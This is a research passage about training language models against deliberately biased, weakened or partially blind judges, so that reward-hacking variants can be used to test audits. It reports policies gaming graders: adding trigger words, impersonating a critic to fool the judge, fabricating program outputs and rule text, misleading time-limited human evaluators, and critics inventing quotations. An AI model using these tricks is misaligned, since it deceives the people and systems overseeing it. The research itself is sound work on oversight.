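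The resulting models are more useful for testing whether a detector confuses incompetence with exploitation. A variant that exploits its judge usually also gives worse answers than the clean control, and an auditor might flag it for that reason alone. Researchers can train a second model with random noise until it is about as inaccurate as the variant, then run the same audit on both. If the auditor flags them equally often, the results are not evidence that the auditor can recognize exploitation.

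Two judges with matching error rates may not produce equally weak models. Control 4 in the sample specification accepts 60% of wrong answers, which gives a J of about 0.4, and the policy trained against it may still learn a good deal. Researchers may need to try several noise rates to match the models' true accuracy. Whole-group flips of up to 30% barely weakened Qwen3 8B, so flipping individual answers is probably a better way to get a weak model. Noise rates that bring J close to 0 are unreliable because the results vary so much from run to run.

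J also has to stay above zero. If J is negative, the judge prefers wrong answers, and the equations predict that one kind of wrong answer will replace the others, which would give the control its own characteristic flaw. Other parts of the reward can also teach the policy something. On average, Plesner and colleagues' runs at 50% noise ended below the untrained model's score. They first rose above it, to a best score of 0.599, possibly because the penalty for missing code still taught the policy to format its answers. It is therefore worth sorting a sample of the control's wrong answers by type before using the control to measure false alarms.

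## Giving the judge a known bias

Researchers teach a policy a particular flaw by giving the judge systematic errors tied to a feature such as a word, a format or a tone. They build such judges in two main ways, depending on whether the task has definite answers.

### Two constructions

For questions with a definite answer, researchers start with an accurate checker that compares the policy's answer with the key. A short program then looks for the chosen feature and can override the checker's verdict. To create false positives, the program gives a reward of 1 to any answer that is correct or contains the feature. To create false negatives, it gives a reward of 1 only to correct answers that lack the feature. Researchers can combine the two rules, as long as they decide how to score an answer that meets both. They can also apply a rule only some of the time.

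Essays and medical advice need a graded score. Wang and colleagues biased such scores in CHERRL, their environment for studying reward hacking. One language model grades the answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The same model, given different instructions, then ignores quality and reports only whether the feature is present. A program combines the two:

J_biased = J_unbiased + α × bonus

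The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. Quality scores run from 0 to 1, so an answer with a quality score of 0.4 gets 0.9 if it has the feature and beats one without the feature whose quality score is 0.8.

The two constructions differ once the policy puts the feature in every answer. Under the overruling rule for false positives, every answer earns 1, so all the advantages are zero and the policy stops learning. Under the bonus, every answer gets the same extra half point, which cancels out of the advantages, so the policy can still learn from differences in quality.

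### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues used the overruling rule on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, the policy generated four answers to each of 64 new questions.

In each run, the judge made one kind of error. Some judges accepted any answer that contained a given word, or any answer within a set percentage of the correct one. Others rejected correct answers either for containing a common LaTeX marker for displayed formulas or for lacking it. For comparison, the researchers also trained models against judges that made random errors. They then tested the models on 500 new questions, with 16 answers to each. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of answers that were correct.

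| Judge used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with the formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
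| Rejects answers without the formula marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts relative errors below 0.1 | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts relative errors below 1 | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe three kinds of damage. In a delay, true accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below the clean run. In a collapse, it falls, here almost to zero. Random errors and false negatives tied to a feature caused delays, while false positives tied to a feature caused plateaus or collapse. Delays and plateaus are hard to tell apart in runs of fixed length. OLMo ended 13.5 points below its clean run when the judge randomly rejected half of its correct answers, which is a large gap for a delay.

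False negatives can also lead a policy to learn odd habits. In another experiment, the judge rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that somehow kept the language-detection software from identifying its answers as English. After getting around the rule, both models improved at arithmetic.

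The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they changed with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. This model never wrote "python" during training, so the judge with the "python" bias did it no harm. Tolerating relative errors had only caused plateaus in the other models, but it made this one collapse at every threshold except 0.0001. Egashira and colleagues think this is because the model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses put little pressure on it to improve.

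### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Both words earned the same automatic reward, but the policy adopted the style of answer that went with each word instead of just adding the word to its usual answers. The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and worked through the sum above step by step, correctly reaching 79.637. The model rewarded for "python" wrote a program, which it could not run, and made up an output of −33.054.

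Qwen kept much of its ability when trained against the "Certainly" judge. With 16 attempts per question, it solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% for the clean model and 4.0% for the "python" model. The "Certainly" model had become less reliable, probably because the judge's scores no longer separated right answers from wrong ones once every answer began with "Certainly".

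Egashira and colleagues measure the link between a feature and correctness with the conditional advantage. They take answers from the starting model and calculate each one's advantage A* using an accurate judge. For a feature t, they then average over S_t, the set of answers that contain it:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t

Suppose one of four answers is correct. Its advantage is +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. A phrase that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2 ≈ +0.58. A phrase that appears only in two wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

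To test the idea, the researchers looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting answers. They trained OLMo separately on 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and on about the same number with a negative one, using each phrase as the judge's trigger. Four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase the judge accepts | Share of starting answers | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
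|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that correlated with correct answers led to plateaus, even when they were fairly rare at first. Phrases that correlated with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common and tended to disappear if they were rare. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. The evidence is limited because each phrase had only one run, and 18 runs hit a time limit before their planned 300 steps. The researchers also chose phrases over single words partly because phrases gave a more consistent trend.

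A mathematical model by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, helps to explain these outcomes. They assume a judge that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. For correct answers (G), hacks (H) and rejected answers (N), let s be the average direction in which the model's parameters must move to make that group more likely. Under idealized training, q grows exactly when

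(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. The second is never negative and grows with q. If hacks are rare, the first term determines whether the trick spreads, so a trick with a negative first term fades. The second term can outweigh a negative first term if hacks are common, and the trick then spreads. This fits the difference between "let me verify" and "reason step by", although Egashira and colleagues did not measure these quantities.

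Moya and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a digit-replacement task in which the judge checked only the last two digits. Each question came with a hint that had the right ending but was otherwise wrong. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture containing 30% correct answers and 30% hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

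The same feature can help one model and harm another. According to *Spurious Rewards* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math models often write solutions in a Python-like style without running any code, and those solutions tend to be better. That may explain why even random rewards, which make the style more common, can improve these models. Researchers need to measure conditional advantage on the policy and task they plan to use, since a word's effect may differ with another policy or task.

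### When a narrower tolerance does more harm

Egashira and colleagues also took a judge that tolerated both overestimates and underestimates and changed it to tolerate only one or the other. The new judge made fewer mistakes at the start of training, because it accepted only some of the wrong answers that the original accepted. But the policies trained against it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

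Suppose the true answer is 100 and the judge accepts anything from 90 to 110. A policy that isn't yet precise does best by aiming at 100, because its errors in either direction then stay within the range. Once its answers all fall within that range, the judge stops rewarding further precision. If the judge accepts only 100 to 110, the same policy loses its reward whenever it falls slightly short of 100, so it does better by consistently overestimating, aiming at about 105.

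### Biases in rubric scores

With CHERRL, Wang and colleagues tested whether policies also learn biases in graded scores. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets: HealthBench, which contains medical questions, and VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. On each dataset, they tried four biases:

- The lexical bias rewarded certain words or phrases, such as closing with "feel free" to ask more.
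- The tone bias rewarded good wishes and polite, reassuring endings.
- The self-praise bias rewarded claims that the answer met the user's needs.
- The format bias rewarded a fixed structure, such as exactly three headed parts.

They used two signals to determine when hacking began. The gap G is the average difference between the biased and unbiased scores at a training step. The prevalence M is the percentage of high-scoring answers (those with a biased score of at least 0.99) that contain the feature, according to a separate text-matching rule. Onset is the first step at which both signals, averaged over five steps, reach their thresholds. The thresholds were 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 for the gap and 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% for the prevalence.

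Both signals measure how common the feature has become, not whether quality has stopped improving. Since each bonus adds 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earned it. The prevalence measure also favors answers with the feature, because they need a quality score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while plain answers need 0.99. Researchers therefore also have to check that a policy's unbiased score has leveled off or fallen before they conclude that it is hacking. The unbiased score did level off or fall in the six runs that Wang and colleagues count as hacking.

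| Dataset | Bias | Onset step (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | – |
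| HealthBench | Format | No hacking | – |

### Which biases policies find early

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in onset to how strongly each feature is associated with good answers. They looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and counted an answer as successful if its unbiased score was above 0.5. They measured the association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. For example, if 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the odds ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.17/0.83) ≈ 0.54.

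Within each dataset, biases with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets, probably because a policy learning to write better answers also produces more of a feature that goes with them, and so receives the bonus more often. The pattern is weaker across datasets, since the lexical bias on VerInstruct had the highest odds ratio but only the third-earliest onset. The odds ratio also depends on when researchers measure it. For the format bias on VerInstruct, it was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60, and the earlier figure would have suggested a much earlier onset. Wang and colleagues found the same general relationship with other values of α, but six runs with one policy are weak evidence that it holds generally.

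How fast a bias spreads after onset seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce the feature. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature in 300 trials, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% for format. The format bias also spread the most slowly. On VerInstruct, its prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

Hacking made the models worse at the kind of task they had trained for. IFBench, in the table below, is a separate test of instruction following.

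| Model | HealthBench score after HealthBench training | IFBench score after VerInstruct training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, untrained | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Control, no added bias | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Lexical bias | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Tone bias | 43.2 | No hacking |
| Format bias | No hacking | 27.3 |
| Self-praise bias | 36.1 | 23.7 |

All six variants did worse than their control, though on HealthBench the lexical and tone variants still beat the original model. On both datasets, self-praise had the lowest odds ratio and reduced performance the most, much as phrases with a negative conditional advantage did in the arithmetic task.

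The damage did not always show up on general benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a broad benchmark graded by a language model, the self-praise variant from VerInstruct scored 10.5 and its control scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the learned habits misled that grader too.

### The two settings without hacking

On HealthBench, the policy began exploiting the tone bias earlier than any other bias, but on VerInstruct the same policy, with the same bonus, never exploited it. The format bias was exploited on VerInstruct but not on HealthBench. In the two settings without exploitation, the biased and unbiased scores stayed roughly in line throughout training.

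Wang and colleagues suggest that the features were too rare for the policy to find. Answers to detailed instructions seldom end with good wishes, and answers to complex medical questions seldom follow a rigid format. They expect longer training would eventually produce hacking, but did not test this. Inability is unlikely to explain the result for tone, because Qwen3-4B produced the tone in nearly 99% of trials when asked. Rarity also explains why the reward for "python" had no effect on the instruction-tuned model in the arithmetic experiments. The exposure, as Lyu and colleagues call it, was close to zero.

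The published odds ratios cover only the six runs with hacking, so they may help predict when a policy will exploit a bias but not whether it will do so at all. A feature with a high odds ratio could still be too rare to matter.

The two models are still useful for testing oversight methods because they did not learn the intended flaw, even though their judges were biased. An auditor who reports that flaw anyway may be relying on what they know about the judge instead of what the model does.

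### Choosing a bias that produces the intended flaw

When choosing a bias, researchers should pay more attention to which answers the judge gets wrong than to how often it errs. The rule against English and the one-sided tolerance both had effects that their initial error rates would not have predicted. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion in their review and add that the starting policy determines whether the model will find an exploitable error during training. In one study they cite, Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

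It makes sense to sample the starting policy on the training questions before choosing which feature the judge will favor. Egashira and colleagues used 16 answers to each of 640 questions to estimate how often each phrase appeared and whether it was correlated with correct answers. A common feature that is correlated with good answers will probably produce a capable model with a recognizable habit. If a common feature is correlated with bad answers, the policy may collapse. A model that gets 0.6% of sums right is a poor test for an audit because anyone who tries it will notice that something is wrong.

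Researchers can make a collapse less severe by having the judge apply the rule less consistently. When the judge accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, the models learned slowly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they stopped exploiting the word, so there was no flaw left to detect.

Another option is to use the accurate judge for some of the training steps. For biases that otherwise caused a plateau, using it once every 10 steps restored most of the lost accuracy. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most of these runs, the policy kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Researchers could use such a model to test whether an audit can find a learned habit without a drop in accuracy as a clue.

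Combining biases is riskier, because one bias can change how the policy responds to another. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen and OLMo against a judge that accepted answers containing "Certainly" but rejected everything in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and rarely wrote "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed, although neither rule had caused a collapse on its own.

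## Making the judge less capable than the model it grades

Researchers can use a judge that isn't good enough at the task to grade it reliably. Its mistakes then come from its own limitations, whereas researchers who give a judge a bias choose its mistakes themselves. Developers face a similar situation whenever an older model, or a person in a hurry, has to grade a more capable model's work.

### What the judge loses

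There are five main ways to make a judge less capable:

| Change to the judge | What the judge loses |
|---|---|
| A smaller model | Knowledge and skill needed to follow the solution |
| No written reasoning | The chance to work through the solution before deciding |
| A cap on the length of its reply | Room to check more than a step or two |
| No reference answer | A correct result to compare with the policy's answer |
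| Less time, for a human judge | The chance to reread a source or test a program |

Removing the reference answer changes the judge's task. In the sample specification, a judge with half a billion parameters is good enough because it only has to compare the policy's answer with the reference answer. Without the reference, it would have to find any mistake in the solution or solve the problem itself.

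Making the judge less capable gives researchers more control over how many mistakes it makes than over which ones. A judge that accepts any answer containing "Certainly" has one known weakness. A smaller judge, by contrast, will probably accept more wrong answers than a larger one, but researchers can't predict which ones, because that depends on what the smaller model overlooks and on the mistakes the policy tends to make.

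### Eight judges and two policies

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* varied the judge's size and family. The author first fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 solutions to school word problems. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and had to say immediately whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". The author trained 12 pairings of policy and judge with GRPO, using two to four seeds for each.

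For each pairing, the author set an acceptance threshold that 80% of the policy's correct answers initially passed. The measure of hacking, mentioned earlier, is the fooled fraction:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR is the judge's false positive rate, and FPR₀ is its value before training. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and about 86% in steps 101 to 150. The fooled fraction was therefore about (0.86 − 0.265) / 0.735 ≈ 0.81.

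The table orders the pairings by the judge's AUC before training. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means the judge always scores the correct answer higher. Accuracy and acceptance refer to the policy's answers to 200 held-out problems, before training and at step 150.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | True accuracy (%) | Judge's acceptance (%) |
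|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.374 | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.414 | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.816 | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.673 | 33 → 30 | 60 → 88 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.853 | 33 → 21 | 59 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.654 | 61 → 59 | 69 → 90 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.834 | 33 → 11 | 60 → 91 |
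| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.989 | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.975 | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.980 | 61 → 47 | Not recorded |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.802 | 61 → 44 | 65 → 93 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.965 | 61 → 43 | 78 → 99 |

Acceptance rose in every pairing where the author recorded it. Average accuracy never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting value in any pairing, and it fell under the weaker judges.

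When an answer checker provided the reward instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) and the smaller one gained 2.2 (−1.5 to 5.9). The training recipe itself may therefore have limited the smaller policy's improvement.

The accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, so anyone who watched only those answers could have missed the problem. The policy samples these answers with some randomness. In the four rising pairings the author checked, training had mostly made the sampling less random, so the policy more often gave the answer it was already most likely to give. With the larger policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of sampled answers had risen by 23 points at step 50, while the accuracy of the policy's most likely answers had changed by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin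 of error.

### A wrong sum that a strong judge accepted

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The question is how many they drew altogether. At step 57, the larger policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 5 + 3 = 8 and Quincy drew 8 + 20 = 28. It then wrote:

5 (Randy) + 8 (Peter) + 28 (Quincy) = 31

The total is 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave this solution 0.82 out of 1, well above the acceptance threshold. Everything before the last sum is correct, and the judge could not redo the addition in writing.

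The author and an AI assistant read 220 accepted answers that the checker had marked wrong, and the assistant classified the first mistake in each. The policy had set the problem up wrongly in 127, made an arithmetic slip in 54 and misread a quantity in 28. Arithmetic slips were about equally common with Qwen judges of 1.5 billion parameters (10 of 40 answers), 3 billion (12 of 40) and 7 billion (9 of 40). The samples are small, but they give no sign that a weaker judge led the policy towards this simpler kind of mistake.

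Most of these answers were fluent solutions containing an error, unlike the stock phrases that Lyu and colleagues studied. The starting policy already wrote such solutions, and the judges accepted some of them. The resulting flaw is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary incompetence, which makes a control model of similar accuracy, trained with random noise, especially useful.

A judge's size is also an unreliable guide to how much a policy will exploit it. Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but judges of similar size differed widely between families. Against the smaller policy, the fooled fraction for judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The judges also accepted somewhat different wrong answers, so changing the family can change which errors a judge misses as well as how easily it is fooled. Wrong answers that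 got past the smallest Qwen2.5 judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, while those that got past the larger Qwen2.5 judges sometimes did.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

One account of this kind of hacking is that it depends on the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Another is that it depends on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's. If the judge's ability is decisive, researchers can measure how exploitable a weak judge is with one policy and expect similar results with another. If the gap is decisive, they have to repeat the measurement for every policy.

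*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* defines the gap as logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The author chose two pairs of experiments in advance to test the second account, in which this gap sets the pace of hacking. In one pair, the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 2.40, while the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 1.49. If the account is right, the first judge should take at least as long to be fooled as the second. Instead, its fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the second, and ended up twice as high. The results of the other pair differed in the same direction.

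Judges that discriminated better before training tended to be harder to fool. Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the final fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap between policy and judge was weaker, at −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34). These estimates suggest that the judge's own ability matters more than the gap, but the evidence is inconclusive because the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The gap and the AUC rank the judges identically within each policy, so only comparisons between policies can separate their effects, and there were only two policies.

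The results also provide little evidence about judges weaker than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, compared with the policy's 61%. It also came from a different model generation, and both it and the comparison judge had fooled fractions close to the maximum.

### A judge that the policy outgrows

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that overtakes its judge. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on another model's verdicts. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out competition-style mathematics problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

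The judge saw each solution without the answer key and voted on it eight times. The reward was the share of votes in favour. As training continued, the reward kept rising, but the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's reliability, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, also fell. This coefficient is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are no better than chance.

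The policy had learned to impersonate other participants. Its instructions mentioned a critic called Bob, who took no part in this version of the training. About 90% of its answers included remarks in the voice of Bob or the judge by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60% of the way through. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the letters left after lunch, given that letter 8 has already been typed. The policy assumed that letter 9 always remains and is typed first, which gave 128 orders. The correct number is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type it at any point in the afternoon. The policy added several imaginary reviews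 after its solution, including "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the wrong answer.

### Adding a critic

In the debate version, the policy also plays Bob, who reads the solution and writes a short critique that the judge sees before voting. If the solution gets 75% of the votes, the critic's reward is the other 25%. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate made up about 45% of the difference.

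Slower training may explain some of that stability. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, but that advantage is only 2 points. They also acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several answers to one question as independent.

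They then weakened the judge further by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge faster. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it more. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of the stronger judge with a critique alone. The reply had not helped in preliminary experiments with the stronger judge.

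The arguments got worse with the weakened judge. The critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge tended to believe it. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations. The solver's accuracy still improved, so a policy trained this way may solve problems well but criticize dishonestly. An audit of such a variant needs to examine both the solver and critic roles.

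Debate also depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, although they sometimes left too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably end with the critic hacking the judge.

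A critic can also fail to help if the judge is too weak to use its criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, without any training. Debate helped in three of them, and in those three the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

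### Judges that reason before they grade

Written reasoning also matters on open-ended tasks, but the results are harder to interpret. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference evaluator, scoring answers to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had been trained to imitate the reference's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these judges.

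Every judge that scored immediately, without reasoning first, was eventually hacked. Its own scores approached the maximum, while the reference's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference's scores kept rising.

A judge's agreement with the reference before policy training did not predict which of these would happen. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure on which 100 is perfect.

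| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from the reference | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitating the reference | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, imitating brief reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Severe hacking |
| 4B, imitating long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
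| 8B, imitating long reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

But a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge got its high scores through a trick, which the researchers found throughout the more than 100 outputs they read. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct and made up the text of the rule. The reference scored this highly even though its instructions warned about manipulative answers, and rewriting those instructions did not help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

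One possible explanation is that the judges learned the reference's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so whatever fooled them also fooled the reference. Policies trained against judges that learned to reason without imitating the reference did not get high reference scores, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

When researchers make flawed models, turning off the judge's reasoning can therefore change both what the policy learns and how quickly it starts hacking. The more capable judge produced the more deceptive policy here, and researchers relying only on the reference evaluator would have missed the deception. It is safer to use a reference evaluator that did not help train the judge, and to have people read a sample of the highest-scoring answers.

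### People with limited time

In an earlier experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy that exploits an automatic reward also becomes better at misleading people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), they asked 35 people to grade answers about long stories and 10 students to grade programs. The table shows how often these graders accepted wrong answers from the policy before and after training.

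| Task | Reward used in training | Evaluators' time limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model for this task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | General reward model | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the policy's true accuracy. The trained policy made up more convincing evidence about the stories and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Only the evaluators worked under a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show what a policy learns when hurried people supply its reward.

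In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later found serious problems with the story experiments. The reward models never saw the stories. The policy saw only a short opening portion, which was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. Chandna and colleagues say the original team considers this limited information part of a realistic design, although the original paper does not mention it.

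A rerun of the experiment with the general reward model gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of hacking. When the text was cut again but the other changes were kept, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text thus explains much of the policy's failure to improve, while the older model or the lack of reasoning may have contributed to the hacking. The rerun did not include the human evaluation or training for the other two settings, so part of the original result could still hold.

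Researchers should check that a policy has enough information to answer correctly before blaming its persuasive but wrong answers on a weak judge. If it doesn't, training against even an excellent judge can't make it answer correctly.

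## Hiding the process, tool outputs or execution from the judge

A judge that grades well can still reward bad work if it sees only part of what the policy did. Researchers create this weakness by deleting part of the record before the judge reads it. This leaves the judge's ability intact, unlike turning off its written reasoning. The policy keeps all its information, and the same judge with the full record can serve as the reference evaluator.

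### What researchers can hide

| Hidden from the judge | What the judge still sees | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The final answer | Correct answers reached by recall, guesswork or invalid steps |
| Tool outputs | The tool calls and the answer | Calls whose results the policy ignores or misreports |
| Whether code ran | The policy's report on its program | A sound-looking report of a test that never ran |
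| Cited sources | The claims and citations | Invented quotations, or real sources that do not support the claim |
| Later consequences | The advice | Advice that pleases at first and turns out badly |

Training reinforces a hidden flaw when the flaw improves something the judge does see. For instance, a policy that skips a test it would have failed can submit a better-looking report. Hiding a step does not in itself reward doing it badly, because answers that look identical to the judge earn the same score on average.

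The specification should therefore state what the policy could gain from the omission and whether the hidden step is part of the task. As Gupta and Joshi point out, a correct answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive only if the designers wanted valid reasoning.

### Judging from a partial record

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a policy learns from an evaluator who sees only part of each trajectory (the full sequence of states that the policy's actions lead to). In their model of RLHF, the evaluator compares pairs of trajectories. Each trajectory s has a true return G(s), its total reward. The evaluator sees only the observations O(s) and forms a belief B about which trajectories could have produced them. The apparent return is the average true return under that belief:

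G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over the possible trajectories s′

The evaluator usually prefers the trajectory with the higher apparent return, and more reliably so when the difference is large. If each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the apparent return, G_obs, up to a constant. It therefore trains the policy to maximize the average apparent return, J_obs, instead of the average true return, J.

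The evaluator can err in two directions:

Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

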